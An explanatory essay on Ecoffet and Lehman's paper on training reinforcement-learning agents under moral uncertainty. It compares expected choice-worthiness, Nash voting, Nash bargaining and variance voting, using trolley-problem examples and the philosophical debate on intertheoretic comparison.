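# Ecoffet and Lehman's Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty

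## Moral uncertainty in a learning agent, and why moral scores cannot simply be added

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, is about how to train an agent when nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman did the work at Uber AI Labs and first posted the paper in June 2020. They published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021, by which time both had moved to OpenAI.

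Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, had by then produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, games in which only winning counts. A household robot has no such single measure of success, because a robotic vacuum can clean the floor and still break a vase or hurt the cat. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral capabilities, had already written particular moral theories into programs. Ecoffet and Lehman asked which theory such a program ought to follow, given that people, including philosophers, disagree about ethics. They proposed that the agent act under moral uncertainty, dividing its belief among several theories and behaving in a way that reflects that division.

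Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, and it can remain even when the facts are known. A driver who cannot tell whether the shape on the road is a child or a plastic bag is uncertain about a fact. But even a driver who knows exactly who will be hit may not know whether swerving into one person is worse than running into five.

The paper's examples all come from two families of moral theory, utilitarianism and deontology. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being. Under deontology, loosely speaking, whether an action is right depends on whether it follows certain rules. A deontologist with a rule against lying might tell the truth even if somebody dies as a result, while a utilitarian would lie to save the life. The two also differ on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Under many deontological theories, punching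 a stranger is worse than failing to stop somebody else from doing so, but utilitarians usually consider the two equally bad.

The trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 article by Philippa Foot, illustrates that second disagreement. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and a switch can divert it onto a side track where one person is standing. Ecoffet and Lehman vary the number of people on the main track, X. A utilitarian who counts harms will throw the switch whenever X is greater than 1. A deontologist may reply that the harm on the main track results from inaction, which is relatively permissible, while throwing the switch actively injures an innocent bystander.

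Someone who finds both answers partly convincing has some credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. In Ecoffet and Lehman's framework, the credences come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people with a stake in the matter. The agent does not revise them from experience, though Ecoffet and Lehman suggest this as an ambitious direction for later research. A designer can change the credences without retraining the agent, because they are an input to its neural networks and training covers a wide range of them.

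### From one reward to several scores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is in a state *s*, such as a square on a grid with a trolley two squares from a fork. It takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to that transition. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Over many episodes of trial and error, the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much total reward as it can.

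Ecoffet and Lehman replace the reward with a separate choice-worthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′) for each moral theory *i*, which scores an action and its immediate outcome according to that theory. For someone who fully believes a single theory, this makes no substantive difference, since the best policy is the one with the largest sum of that theory's scores over time. With two theories, a single agent has to pursue two sums.

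To find a compromise, the agent needs to know how much each theory has riding on each action. That is the job of the Q-value:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵢᵗ Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total future choice-worthiness, according to theory *i*, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. The discount factor γᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later scores. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that choosing a discount factor is itself an ethical choice, because it determines how much moral priority the present has over the future. Their episodes are short, so they set γᵢ to 1, which gives later scores full weight.

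The policy in this definition is the compromise policy, which reflects the influence of all the theories. Suppose the agent steps towards the switch. The utilitarian Q-value of that step is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep following the compromise policy, not a purely utilitarian one. If the compromise is to turn back before reaching the switch, the step achieves nothing by utilitarian standards.

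Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty typically picture one choice between complete options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, treat an option as a statement that the person choosing could make true at that moment. A natural example would be "the trolley goes down the side track". The agent on the grid instead chooses moves of one square up, down, left or right while the trolley rolls on, and it diverts the trolley by being on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. Hardly any single move is right or wrong in itself. Moves matter because they affect what happens and which moral choices come up later. For example, an agent that has wandered out of reach of the switch can no longer choose whether to divert the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman regard distinguishing the philosopher's "action"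 from the reinforcement learner's as one of their key contributions.

The framework requires a moral theory to score every action in every state. The scores must be cardinal, meaning that the size of the gaps between them carries information as well as their order. Many theories do not provide such scores. Kantian ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes, sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and does not specify whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Ecoffet and Lehman set such theories aside for simplicity, but refer to a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill to turn a bare ranking into scores with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points according to its place in the ranking.

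John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any preferences meeting certain axioms of rationality can be represented by numbers. But even in a properly cardinal theory, the zero point and the unit are a free choice, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is harmless within one theory, since multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the preferences they express unchanged.

### Adding the scores up

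The natural way to combine several theories is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, or MEC. The agent multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and treats the total as an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then do the rest.

MEC is appealing because it treats moral uncertainty as decision theory treats factual uncertainty, so a small chance of disaster can outweigh a large chance of a minor gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of two acts, one with a 51% probability of being slightly wrong and the other with a 49% probability of being a moral atrocity. The first is surely the better choice. An agent that follows whichever theory it finds most credible, a rule called My Favourite Theory, cannot take this difference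 in severity into account.

Adding scores is flawed because the sum depends on each theory's units. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger for no moral reason, and they will dominate the sum. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this on the classic trolley problem by writing the same deontological theory on two scales. They call the second version "boosted".

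| | Switch (harm to one person) | Do nothing (harm to X people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

Suppose X = 5 and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. On the first scale, switching has an expected choice-worthiness of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1, and doing nothing has 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3, so the agent throws the switch. On the boosted scale, doing nothing still has −3, but switching has 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6, so the agent does nothing. The decision changes even though the facts of the case, the beliefs and the preferences are all the same.

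With credence *c* in utilitarianism, MEC favours switching when *c* is above 1/X on the first scale, but only when *c* is above 10/(X + 9) on the boosted scale. With five people on the track, the threshold rises from 20% to about 71%.

Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents on both versions. They drew X at random between 1 and 10 in each training episode, trained for 10 million steps, and then ran the agent once for each of 90,000 combinations of credence and X to map where it switched or did nothing. Under MEC, the map depended strongly on the scale. Under variance voting, which first gives every theory's scores the same average spread, the map was the same for both scales. One training run per variant would be weak evidence for a surprising result, but this result follows from the arithmetic, and the runs mainly confirm that a trained agent behaves as the formula implies.

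### Whether moral theories share a scale

MEC would work if there were a correct scale for deontology, but Ecoffet and Lehman hold that there isn't one. Utilitarianism's unit is a person harmed, deontology's is some measure of how far the agent caused the harm, and it is unclear how to convert one into the other. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and it arises even between closely related theories.

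Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, while average utilitarians want the highest average. Suppose a policy would quadruple the population and halve average well-being. Total well-being would double, so rejecting the policy would be wrong under total utilitarianism, but adopting it would be wrong under average utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask which wrong is greater, and there is no obvious way to begin answering.

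Setting one unit of average well-being equal to one unit of total well-being does not help. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) report a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden for a policy under which the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion. If average well-being falls from 1 to 0.5, the policy loses half a unit on the average theory and gains 6 billion units on the total theory. MEC therefore recommends the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average theory. Hedden argues that other exchange rates do not help either, because for a given drop in average well-being, the average theory will outweigh the total theory when the population increase is small enough, and the total theory will outweigh the average theory when it is large enough.

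Several philosophers conclude that value can never be compared across moral theories, including James Hudson (1989), Edward Gracely (1996), and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014). John Broome thinks such comparisons are almost never possible. The most general argument against them starts from what a theory's numbers mean. If the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, that means B for certain is exactly as good as an even gamble between A and C. A theory's ranking of gambles fixes the ratios between such gaps and nothing more, so the unit is arbitrary, and "one unit of deontology is worth two of utilitarianism" has no meaning.

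MacAskill and colleagues think this argument proves too much, because some comparisons seem easy. Two utilitarians might agree about everything to do with humans, while only one of them counts the welfare of animals. Saving a human life surely matters equally on both views. They also argue that two theories can rank every act identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Someone who used to give extra weight to her family and now values everybody equally may have lowered her family to the level of strangers, or raised strangers to the level of family. Her ranking of acts is the same either way, but everyone's welfare matters more on the second view. If they are right, boosted deontology could be a distinct theory on which breaking the rule is ten times as grave, rather than the old theory in new units, and a designer would have to divide credence between the two.

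Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doubts that anyone could do so with good reason, because the usual arguments for a moral theory do not support any particular size for its numbers. The split of credence between a theory and its boosted twin would therefore be as arbitrary as the exchange rate it was meant to replace. This seems a strong reply, at least for the trolley table, where it is hard to imagine what evidence would favour −10 over −1.

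The same article, however, gives up the rule that Gustafsson and Torpman had defended. Gustafsson now argues that methods which avoid comparisons go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and expects an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. If the argument favours the first theory, the agent will face a choice between going up, worth 5 by the first theory and 1 by the second, and going down, worth 4 by both. If it favours the second theory, going up will instead be worth 1 by the first theory and 5 by the second. An agent that cannot compare the theories has little basis for either choice except that going up is better by the more credible theory. But always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by each theory, while always going down has an expected value of 4.

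Gustafsson argues that any method that does not compare theories either falls into this trap or lets a choice depend on options that are no longer open. MEC avoids both faults if the exchange rate stays constant, so it may be the best approach available even if the rate is arbitrary. For the trolley agent, that would mean choosing either −1 or −10 and keeping to it. Gustafsson's examples as they stand do not apply to Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, whose credences stay fixed during an episode, but they would apply to an agent that revised its own credences during one.

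Other philosophers build a common scale from the theories' own scores. They choose a statistical property of those scores, such as the variance or the range between best and worst, and rescale the theories so that it is equal for all of them. Ted Lockhart proposed the range in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), comparing it to counting every ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels. Using the range is attractive because ordinary and boosted deontology in the trolley table become identical once each theory's range is 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the variance.

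Such methods cannot represent a theory with more at stake overall. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with three possible worlds: an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. A utilitarian who counts only humans values these at 0, 100 and 100, while one who gives an animal half the value of a human values them at 0, 100 and 500. Equalising the ranges changes the second set to 0, 20 and 100. The 100 humans lose four-fifths of their value because animals now count as well, which is absurd as an account of what the second utilitarian believes. MacAskill and Ord, who took part in both works, can still consistently favour equalising variance. In the book, they and Bykvist recommend it as a fair procedure for theories that cannot be compared, but reject it as a description of how comparable theories compare. Ecoffet and Lehman use it as a fair procedure.

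A third approach, which Ecoffet and Lehman raise as an alternative to their own assumption, is to ask people. Humans seem able to weigh duties against consequences, which suggests that a common scale might exist but be difficult to find. Researchers could ask human experts for choice-worthiness values directly, or ask them what to do in various cases of moral uncertainty and infer the scale from the answers. If an expert with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology finds the two options equally choice-worthy when five people are on the track, then 0.6 times the utilitarian gap of 4 must equal 0.4 times the deontological gap. The deontological gap is therefore 6.

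For the theory behind this, they cite Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020), which deals with axiologies, theories about what is better than what. Riedener proves, roughly, that the facts about which options are better in light of one's uncertainty can be represented as expected value if both those facts and each axiology satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the facts also satisfy a Pareto condition (an option that is better by some theories and worse by none is better overall). This representation is unique in the relevant respects, and it fixes the exchange rates between theories. Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021) develops the approach at book length.

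MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. People judge that someone with a 20% credence in a strong duty to the poor should give money away because they already have a sense of how much that duty would weigh, so the judgement can't explain the weight. Gustafsson adds that many different sets of judgements would satisfy the axioms, with no basis for choosing between them. The first objection may trouble an engineer less than a philosopher, since someone who needs a usable number can derive it from people's judgements without claiming that those judgements make it true. The second matters more in practice, because two panels of experts could be equally consistent and still give the designer very different scales.

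### Proportional say

Ecoffet and Lehman design their methods for cases where moral theories have no common scale. They adopt a principle of proportional say, by which a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. Doubling every score in a theory should therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, a requirement MEC does not meet. The principle allows more than one procedure because "influence" can be defined mathematically in several ways, and much of the philosophical work on moral uncertainty consists of attempts to define it. But the principle suggests some form of voting among theories. Ecoffet and Lehman make it partly precise by imagining an electorate in which each theory's share of the voters equals its credence and every voter has the same budget of votes.

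Some theories do share a scale, as two utilitarian theories that differ only about animals might, and discarding the comparison between them would waste information. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore follow MacAskill's earlier work and first use MEC to merge all comparable theories into a single "virtual" theory, which then competes with the theories it cannot be compared to.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have since found a fault in this rule. In their example, a first theory, with a credence of 4/9, ranks A above B above C. Two other theories are comparable with each other. One has a credence of 2/9 and scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and the other has a credence of 3/9 and scores them 0, 10 and 20. Merging these two gives scores of 8, 10 and 12, a mild preference for C with a combined credence of 5/9, so C wins the vote. If the agent then loses all belief in the theory with a credence of 2/9,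 which ranked A highest, the first theory's credence rises to 4/7 and A wins. Evidence against a theory has therefore moved the decision in that theory's favour. This happens because the merger turns two strong and nearly balanced preferences into one weak preference, which still counts in the vote with their full combined credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman's tentative remedy is to keep comparable theories separate on their shared scale and adjust that scale as a whole relative to theories that don't share it. Their experiments never use the merging rule, because each includes only one version of utilitarianism and one version of deontology.

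## Nash voting, in which theories compete with a limited budget of votes

One way to give moral theories proportional say is to let them vote on what the agent should do. Ecoffet and Lehman begin with three conditions that a good voting method should meet. Non-dictatorship means that the outcome must not simply follow one theory picked in advance. The Pareto condition means that the agent never chooses B if every theory prefers A to B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that adding an option that is not chosen does not change which of the other options is chosen. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method that turns any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking can meet all conditions of this kind. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that a deterministic voting method has to give up either Pareto or IIA.

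Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but it also applies to moral theories that score their options, as the theories here do, if the scores have no common scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Amartya Sen showed that the extra information in numerical scores does not remove the impossibility unless one voter's scores can be compared with another's. The philosopher Susan Hurley doubted that the theorem applies to moral values at all, because it requires a method that can handle every possible combination of rankings, and a moral value's ranking of a given set of options cannot change as a voter's can. This doubt has less force for an agent on a grid, since a theory's ranking of the same four moves differs from square to square.

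The agent could avoid making any theory a dictator in advance by drawing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it. But it would then never choose an action that no theory ranks first. If one theory scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0, the agent would never choose the second action, even though it almost fully satisfies both theories.

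Some random methods avoid this fault, but Ecoffet and Lehman object to all of them using the example of a "doomsday button" that would shut down the internet forever. Pressing it is terrible according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but very good according to a theory hostile to all technology, which has the remaining 0.1%. Any random method that respects proportional say gives the button some chance of being pressed, so an agent that draws again at every step will eventually press it. At 0.1% per draw, the chance of at least one press is about 63% after a thousand draws. Drawing only once, before deployment, would not help much, because many teams would deploy agents and every revision of the credences would require another draw.

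### How the votes work

Nash voting is deterministic. Each theory has its own learner, a neural network trained to maximise that theory's total choice-worthiness, and the learners jointly control a single agent. Every learner starts an episode with the same budget. At each step, it assigns each available action a positive number to vote for it or a negative number to vote against it. The algorithm subtracts the sum of these votes' absolute values from the learner's budget. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. If a learner's votes exceed its remaining budget, the algorithm shrinks them to fit, which leaves the learner with no budget for the rest of the episode.

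In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman work through one step:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 20% | 80% | |
| Budget before the vote | 3.5 | 2.1 | |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 | |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 | |
| Budget after the vote | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Weighted vote on doing nothing | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weighted vote on switching | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

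The agent throws the switch. Theory 1's learner spent twice as much as its rival but lost, because its votes count for only a quarter as much. The budgets were unequal before the vote, presumably because the learners had spent different amounts earlier in the episode.

Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The goal of training is to reach such an equilibrium. The networks learn at the same time from the same episodes, each adapting to how the other votes.

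Ecoffet and Lehman could instead have set each theory's budget according to its credence and counted every vote equally. They decided against this because the outcome could then depend on how finely one divides up moral theories, which philosophers call the problem of theory individuation. Suppose a vote of size *v* uses up *v*² of a theory's budget, and the agent has a credence of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism. Deontology can cast a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for doing nothing, and utilitarianism can cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for switching, so the agent switches. If the designer then distinguishes two versions of deontology that agree about this case, and gives each a credence of 0.2, each version can cast a vote of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Their combined vote of 0.89 exceeds utilitarianism's 0.77, so the agent does nothing.

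Multiplying votes by credence prevents this reversal, because two halves of deontology then count for as much as the whole. The problem arises only because, under a quadratic cost, smaller votes use less of the budget per unit of vote. In Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments, the cost of a vote is its absolute size, so a budget of 0.4 would buy 0.4 votes and the two formulations would be equivalent.

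### The experiments and their limits

Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting on gridworld versions of the trolley problem. They trained for 10 million steps and mapped the results the same way as in their MEC experiment. Each map covers 300 credence splits and 300 values of X, the number of people on the main track, which can be a fraction.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, chose the learning rate and similar settings "somewhat arbitrarily", and reported maps without statistics. They drew a map every 500,000 steps, 20 per run, and normally published the last one. Where the map kept changing, they published the one they subjectively judged to best represent the equilibrium, and printed all 20 in an appendix, where readers can check the choice. Most of the unstable cases involve Nash voting, and its results are more convincing where an argument independent of the maps supports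 them.

### One dilemma, then two

In the classic trolley problem, throwing the switch should require less credence in utilitarianism as the number of people on the main track grows. Under Nash voting, however, the agent followed whichever theory had more credence, whether two people or ten were in danger. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity.

Ecoffet and Lehman attribute Nash voting's insensitivity to stakes to tactical voting, in which a learner casts the votes that will get it the best result, however strong or weak its theory's preference is. When an episode contains a single dilemma, a learner has nothing else to use its votes on, so it uses them all even if little is at stake.

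When two theories vote on a single decision, the one with more credence must win. Let both budgets be B and let the stronger theory have credence *c*, which is more than one half. Its learner can put the whole budget behind its favourite action, for a weighted vote of *c*B. The other learner can close the gap by at most (1 − *c*)B, whether it votes against that action or for another one, and this is always less than *c*B. In this case Nash voting is equivalent to My Favourite Theory, and the more credible theory is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

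Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents on episodes with two trolley problems in a row. The program drew a new X for the second problem and did not refill the budgets, so the learners had to vote on the first dilemma without knowing the stakes of the second. The agent's choices in the first dilemma showed some sensitivity to X, because a learner facing low stakes had a reason to save its votes. In the last dilemma of an episode, leftover votes are worthless, so the learners again have a reason to spend them all. How far Nash voting responds to stakes therefore depends on how many decisions the designer makes one budget cover.

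### A compromise that nobody votes for

In the double trolley problem, the side track has two people on it, and the agent has a third option: pushing a large man onto the main track, which stops the trolley but harms him. Under deontology, harms from inaction still don't count, and pushing the man is much worse than diverting the trolley. This follows the doctrine of double effect, under which harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

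| | Push the man | Switch (harm to two people) | Do nothing (harm to X people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks switching first, but it looks like a sensible compromise when the credences are close. With five people on the main track, it harms only one more person than the utilitarian optimum and avoids the worst outcome under deontology. Apart from minor artefacts, the Nash voting agent never chooses it. The agent pushes the man at 51% credence in utilitarianism and does nothing at 49%.

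Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the learners had too much information about each other, which allowed the stronger one to counter its opponent perfectly. To test this, they trained a version that randomly assigned each learner one of three theories in each episode: utilitarianism, deontology, or an "altered deontology" in which switching is worse than pushing. Each learner had access to its own theory but not its opponent's. In testing, utilitarianism always faced deontology, and the agent now sometimes chose to switch.

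This supports their explanation less than it may seem to. By the calculation above, the stronger learner can win a single vote without knowing anything about its opponent. Ignorance of the opponent can matter only because the agent takes several moves to reach its destination, so the learners must decide when to use their votes, or because the learners had not fully learned how to vote. The second is a real possibility, since this was one of the runs that never stabilized, and Ecoffet and Lehman had to select which of its maps to publish.

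Nash voting was often unstable in other problems too. The maps kept shifting in the two-dilemma version of the classic trolley problem. With two double trolley problems in a row, Nash voting was completely unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. This matters because adding a second dilemma was the change that had restored some sensitivity to stakes.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tried the quadratic cost, which economists who design voting systems generally prefer. The classic results, with one dilemma or two, were the same. In the double trolley problem, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were nearly equal, but the runs were highly unstable. In another problem, where the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man, the quadratic version sometimes lied and then failed to push. Lying alone saves nobody and breaks a rule, so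 it is no better than doing nothing by utilitarian standards and worse by deontological ones. They therefore attribute the apparent compromises to poor training.

Even perfectly trained learners would be expected to show some unsettled behaviour when credence is split almost evenly. Under a quadratic cost, a learner has more effect by concentrating its votes on one pair of actions than by defending its favourite against two rivals at once. In a single vote among three actions, a theory can therefore be sure of winning only if its credence is above about 54%.

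Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting satisfies Arrow's IIA condition but not his Pareto condition. They point out that Nash equilibria in general can leave every player worse off than necessary. They also note that Nash voting was unaffected by the one irrelevant option they tested, in an experiment designed to expose a weakness of variance voting. They worry that a learner might steer the agent into situations where a great deal is at stake for a rival theory, so that the rival's learner exhausts its budget, but they did not investigate this.

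### Bargaining instead of voting

Nash bargaining is a different method that happens to be named after the same mathematician, John Nash. Nash voting lets learners compete and accepts whatever results. Nash bargaining uses a formula to choose the option that gives the parties the best combination of gains over a fallback, which stands for what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties and choose the option *a* with the largest value of

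(W₁(a) − W₁(d))^C₁ × (W₂(a) − W₂(d))^C₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the two theories' scores, *d* is the fallback, and the credences C₁ and C₂ are exponents. A higher credence makes the product more sensitive to that theory's gains. The options include lotteries over actions, and an option qualifies only if no theory regards it as worse than the fallback.

The formula needs no common scale, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the choice either, because the exponents add up. If the fallback is fixed, the method also satisfies both Pareto and IIA, as Ecoffet and Lehman define it, without a dictator. This does not refute Arrow's theorem, because Arrow's independence condition is different. Under his condition, the comparison of two options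 can't depend on how the parties rank a third, and in Nash bargaining every comparison depends on the fallback. But if a designer can justify a fallback, the choice between Pareto and IIA is less forced than Ecoffet and Lehman suggest.

Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. One fallback that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider gives each theory the lowest score it assigns to any available option. Ecoffet and Lehman did not train a bargaining agent, but we can work out from their table what one would do in the double trolley problem. With five people on the main track, the utilitarian and deontological gains over this fallback are 4 and 0 for pushing, 3 and 3 for switching, and 0 and 4 for doing nothing. The product of the two gains is therefore zero for both pushing and doing nothing. The agent would switch for certain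 whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%, so it would find the compromise that Nash voting misses.

Outside that range it uses a lottery. With 10% credence in utilitarianism, it would throw the switch with 40% probability and otherwise do nothing. In the classic problem it always uses a lottery, because with two options and this fallback, the solution is the same as drawing a theory at random according to the credences, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. Bargaining in that problem is as insensitive to the number of people on the track as Nash voting is, and it brings back the randomness that Ecoffet and Lehman rejected.

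A different fallback can change what the agent does. Another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's candidates, and a natural-sounding one for a trolley problem, is doing nothing. Deontology regards both pushing and switching as worse than doing nothing, so neither would qualify, and the agent would do nothing however small its credence in deontology.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further worries about Nash bargaining. The first is that many people who are torn between two charities want to split their money. Nash bargaining supports this, but it ranks tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one charity as equally good, which these people would probably not accept. The second, which they call the problem of small worlds, is that the answer depends on whether one treats several choices separately or together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two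 die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories, and the choice that matters greatly under one theory matters only slightly under the other. Nash bargaining recommends a coin toss for each choice if she treats them separately, but if she treats them as one, it recommends following each theory on the choice where it has the most at stake. Nash voting has a similar weakness, since its results change with the number of dilemmas in an episode.

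In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of MEC that first equalizes the spread of the theories' scores. In the published version (2024), they leave open which is better.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (*Ergo*, 2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend bargaining with a fallback of their own. They imagine a marketplace where each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the credence in that theory. In the fallback, each representative spends its share as it likes, and the representatives depart from this only for a deal that benefits them. When there is nothing to divide, as in a trolley problem, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding what the agent does equals the credence in its theory.

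In the double trolley problem with five people and evenly split credence, the fallback is thus a coin toss between pushing the man and doing nothing. The toss is worth −3 to utilitarianism and −2 to deontology, while switching is worth −2 and −1, so the representatives agree to switch. In the classic problem they have nothing to trade, so the lottery decides the action. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether an agent should act on such a lottery. One finds it plausible and another "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent takes the action that the lottery would most probably select. In the classic problem, that again means following the more credible theory whatever the stakes.

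Their answer to the problem of small worlds is that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should. It is less clear how this answer would apply to Ecoffet and Lehman's agent, because that agent chooses one move at a time, and no single move determines who is harmed.

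## Variance voting, which equalises the spread of each theory's scores

Ecoffet and Lehman designed variance voting to prevent tactical voting, which they partly blame for the flaws of Nash voting. Human voters can hide their preferences, but a designer who has programmed the moral theories already knows what each theory prefers and can therefore require its votes to match its Q-values.

Only the scale of the votes remains to be settled. For single decisions, MacAskill proposed rescaling each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, a standard measure of spread. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting extends this to an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

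### From Q-values to votes

In a state *s* with *k* available actions, the method first takes the average of theory *i*'s Q-values:

μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

The theory's vote for an action is the amount by which the action beats this average, divided by a number σᵢ:

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

σᵢ measures how far apart the theory's Q-values typically are. Its square is the variance of the Q-values within a state, averaged over the states that the agent visits:

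σᵢ² = E[ (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Σᵢ Cᵢ Vᵢ(s, a)

In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman's slides, Theory 1 has 20% credence, Q-values of 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, and an average variance of 4. Its mean Q-value is −0.5 and its σ is 2, so its votes are 0.75 and −0.75. Theory 2 has 80% credence, Q-values of 0 and 1, and an average variance of 1, which gives votes of −0.5 and 0.5. The credence-weighted totals are −0.25 for doing nothing and 0.25 for switching, so the agent switches.

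Ecoffet and Lehman derive these formulas from Nash voting with a quadratic cost. Suppose an episode lasts *n* steps and each theory has a budget of *nk*. A theory may only cast votes of the form (Qᵢ(s, a) − β(s)) / α, which preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between its Q-values, and the cost of its votes is the sum of their squares. Changing β(s) moves all its votes in a state up or down together, which cannot affect the winner, so the theory should set β(s) to the mean μᵢ(s), which minimises the cost. A smaller α means larger votes, so the theory should then make α as small as the budget allows, which is σᵢ.

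The derivation assumes a fixed sequence of states in the episode, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplifying assumption. In a real episode, the votes determine where the agent goes next and therefore which states enter the average.

### Why the variance

Any measure of spread would remove the arbitrary units, so the choice of variance needs justification. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord start from a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They argue that Lockhart's method, which equalises the range between the best and worst options, violates this principle.

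Their example is Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Equalising the range gives too much power to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes, because the range ignores how the options between the extremes are distributed, while the variance takes all the options into account.

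Two formal arguments support equalising the variance more directly. The first compares a theory with a "uniform" theory, which scores every option the same and so has no influence on any decision. If a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in space, its influence is the distance from that point to the nearest uniform theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, equalising these distances means equalising the variances. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods, one of which equalises the range instead.

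In the second argument, an agent that does not yet know how its credence will be divided gives a theory a tiny amount of extra credence. The chance that this changes a decision between two options is proportional to the gap between their scores on that theory, and so is the benefit of the change by the theory's own standards. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, so equalising it across theories means equalising the variance of their scores. Counting only the chance of changing the decision would favour equalising the average absolute gap instead.

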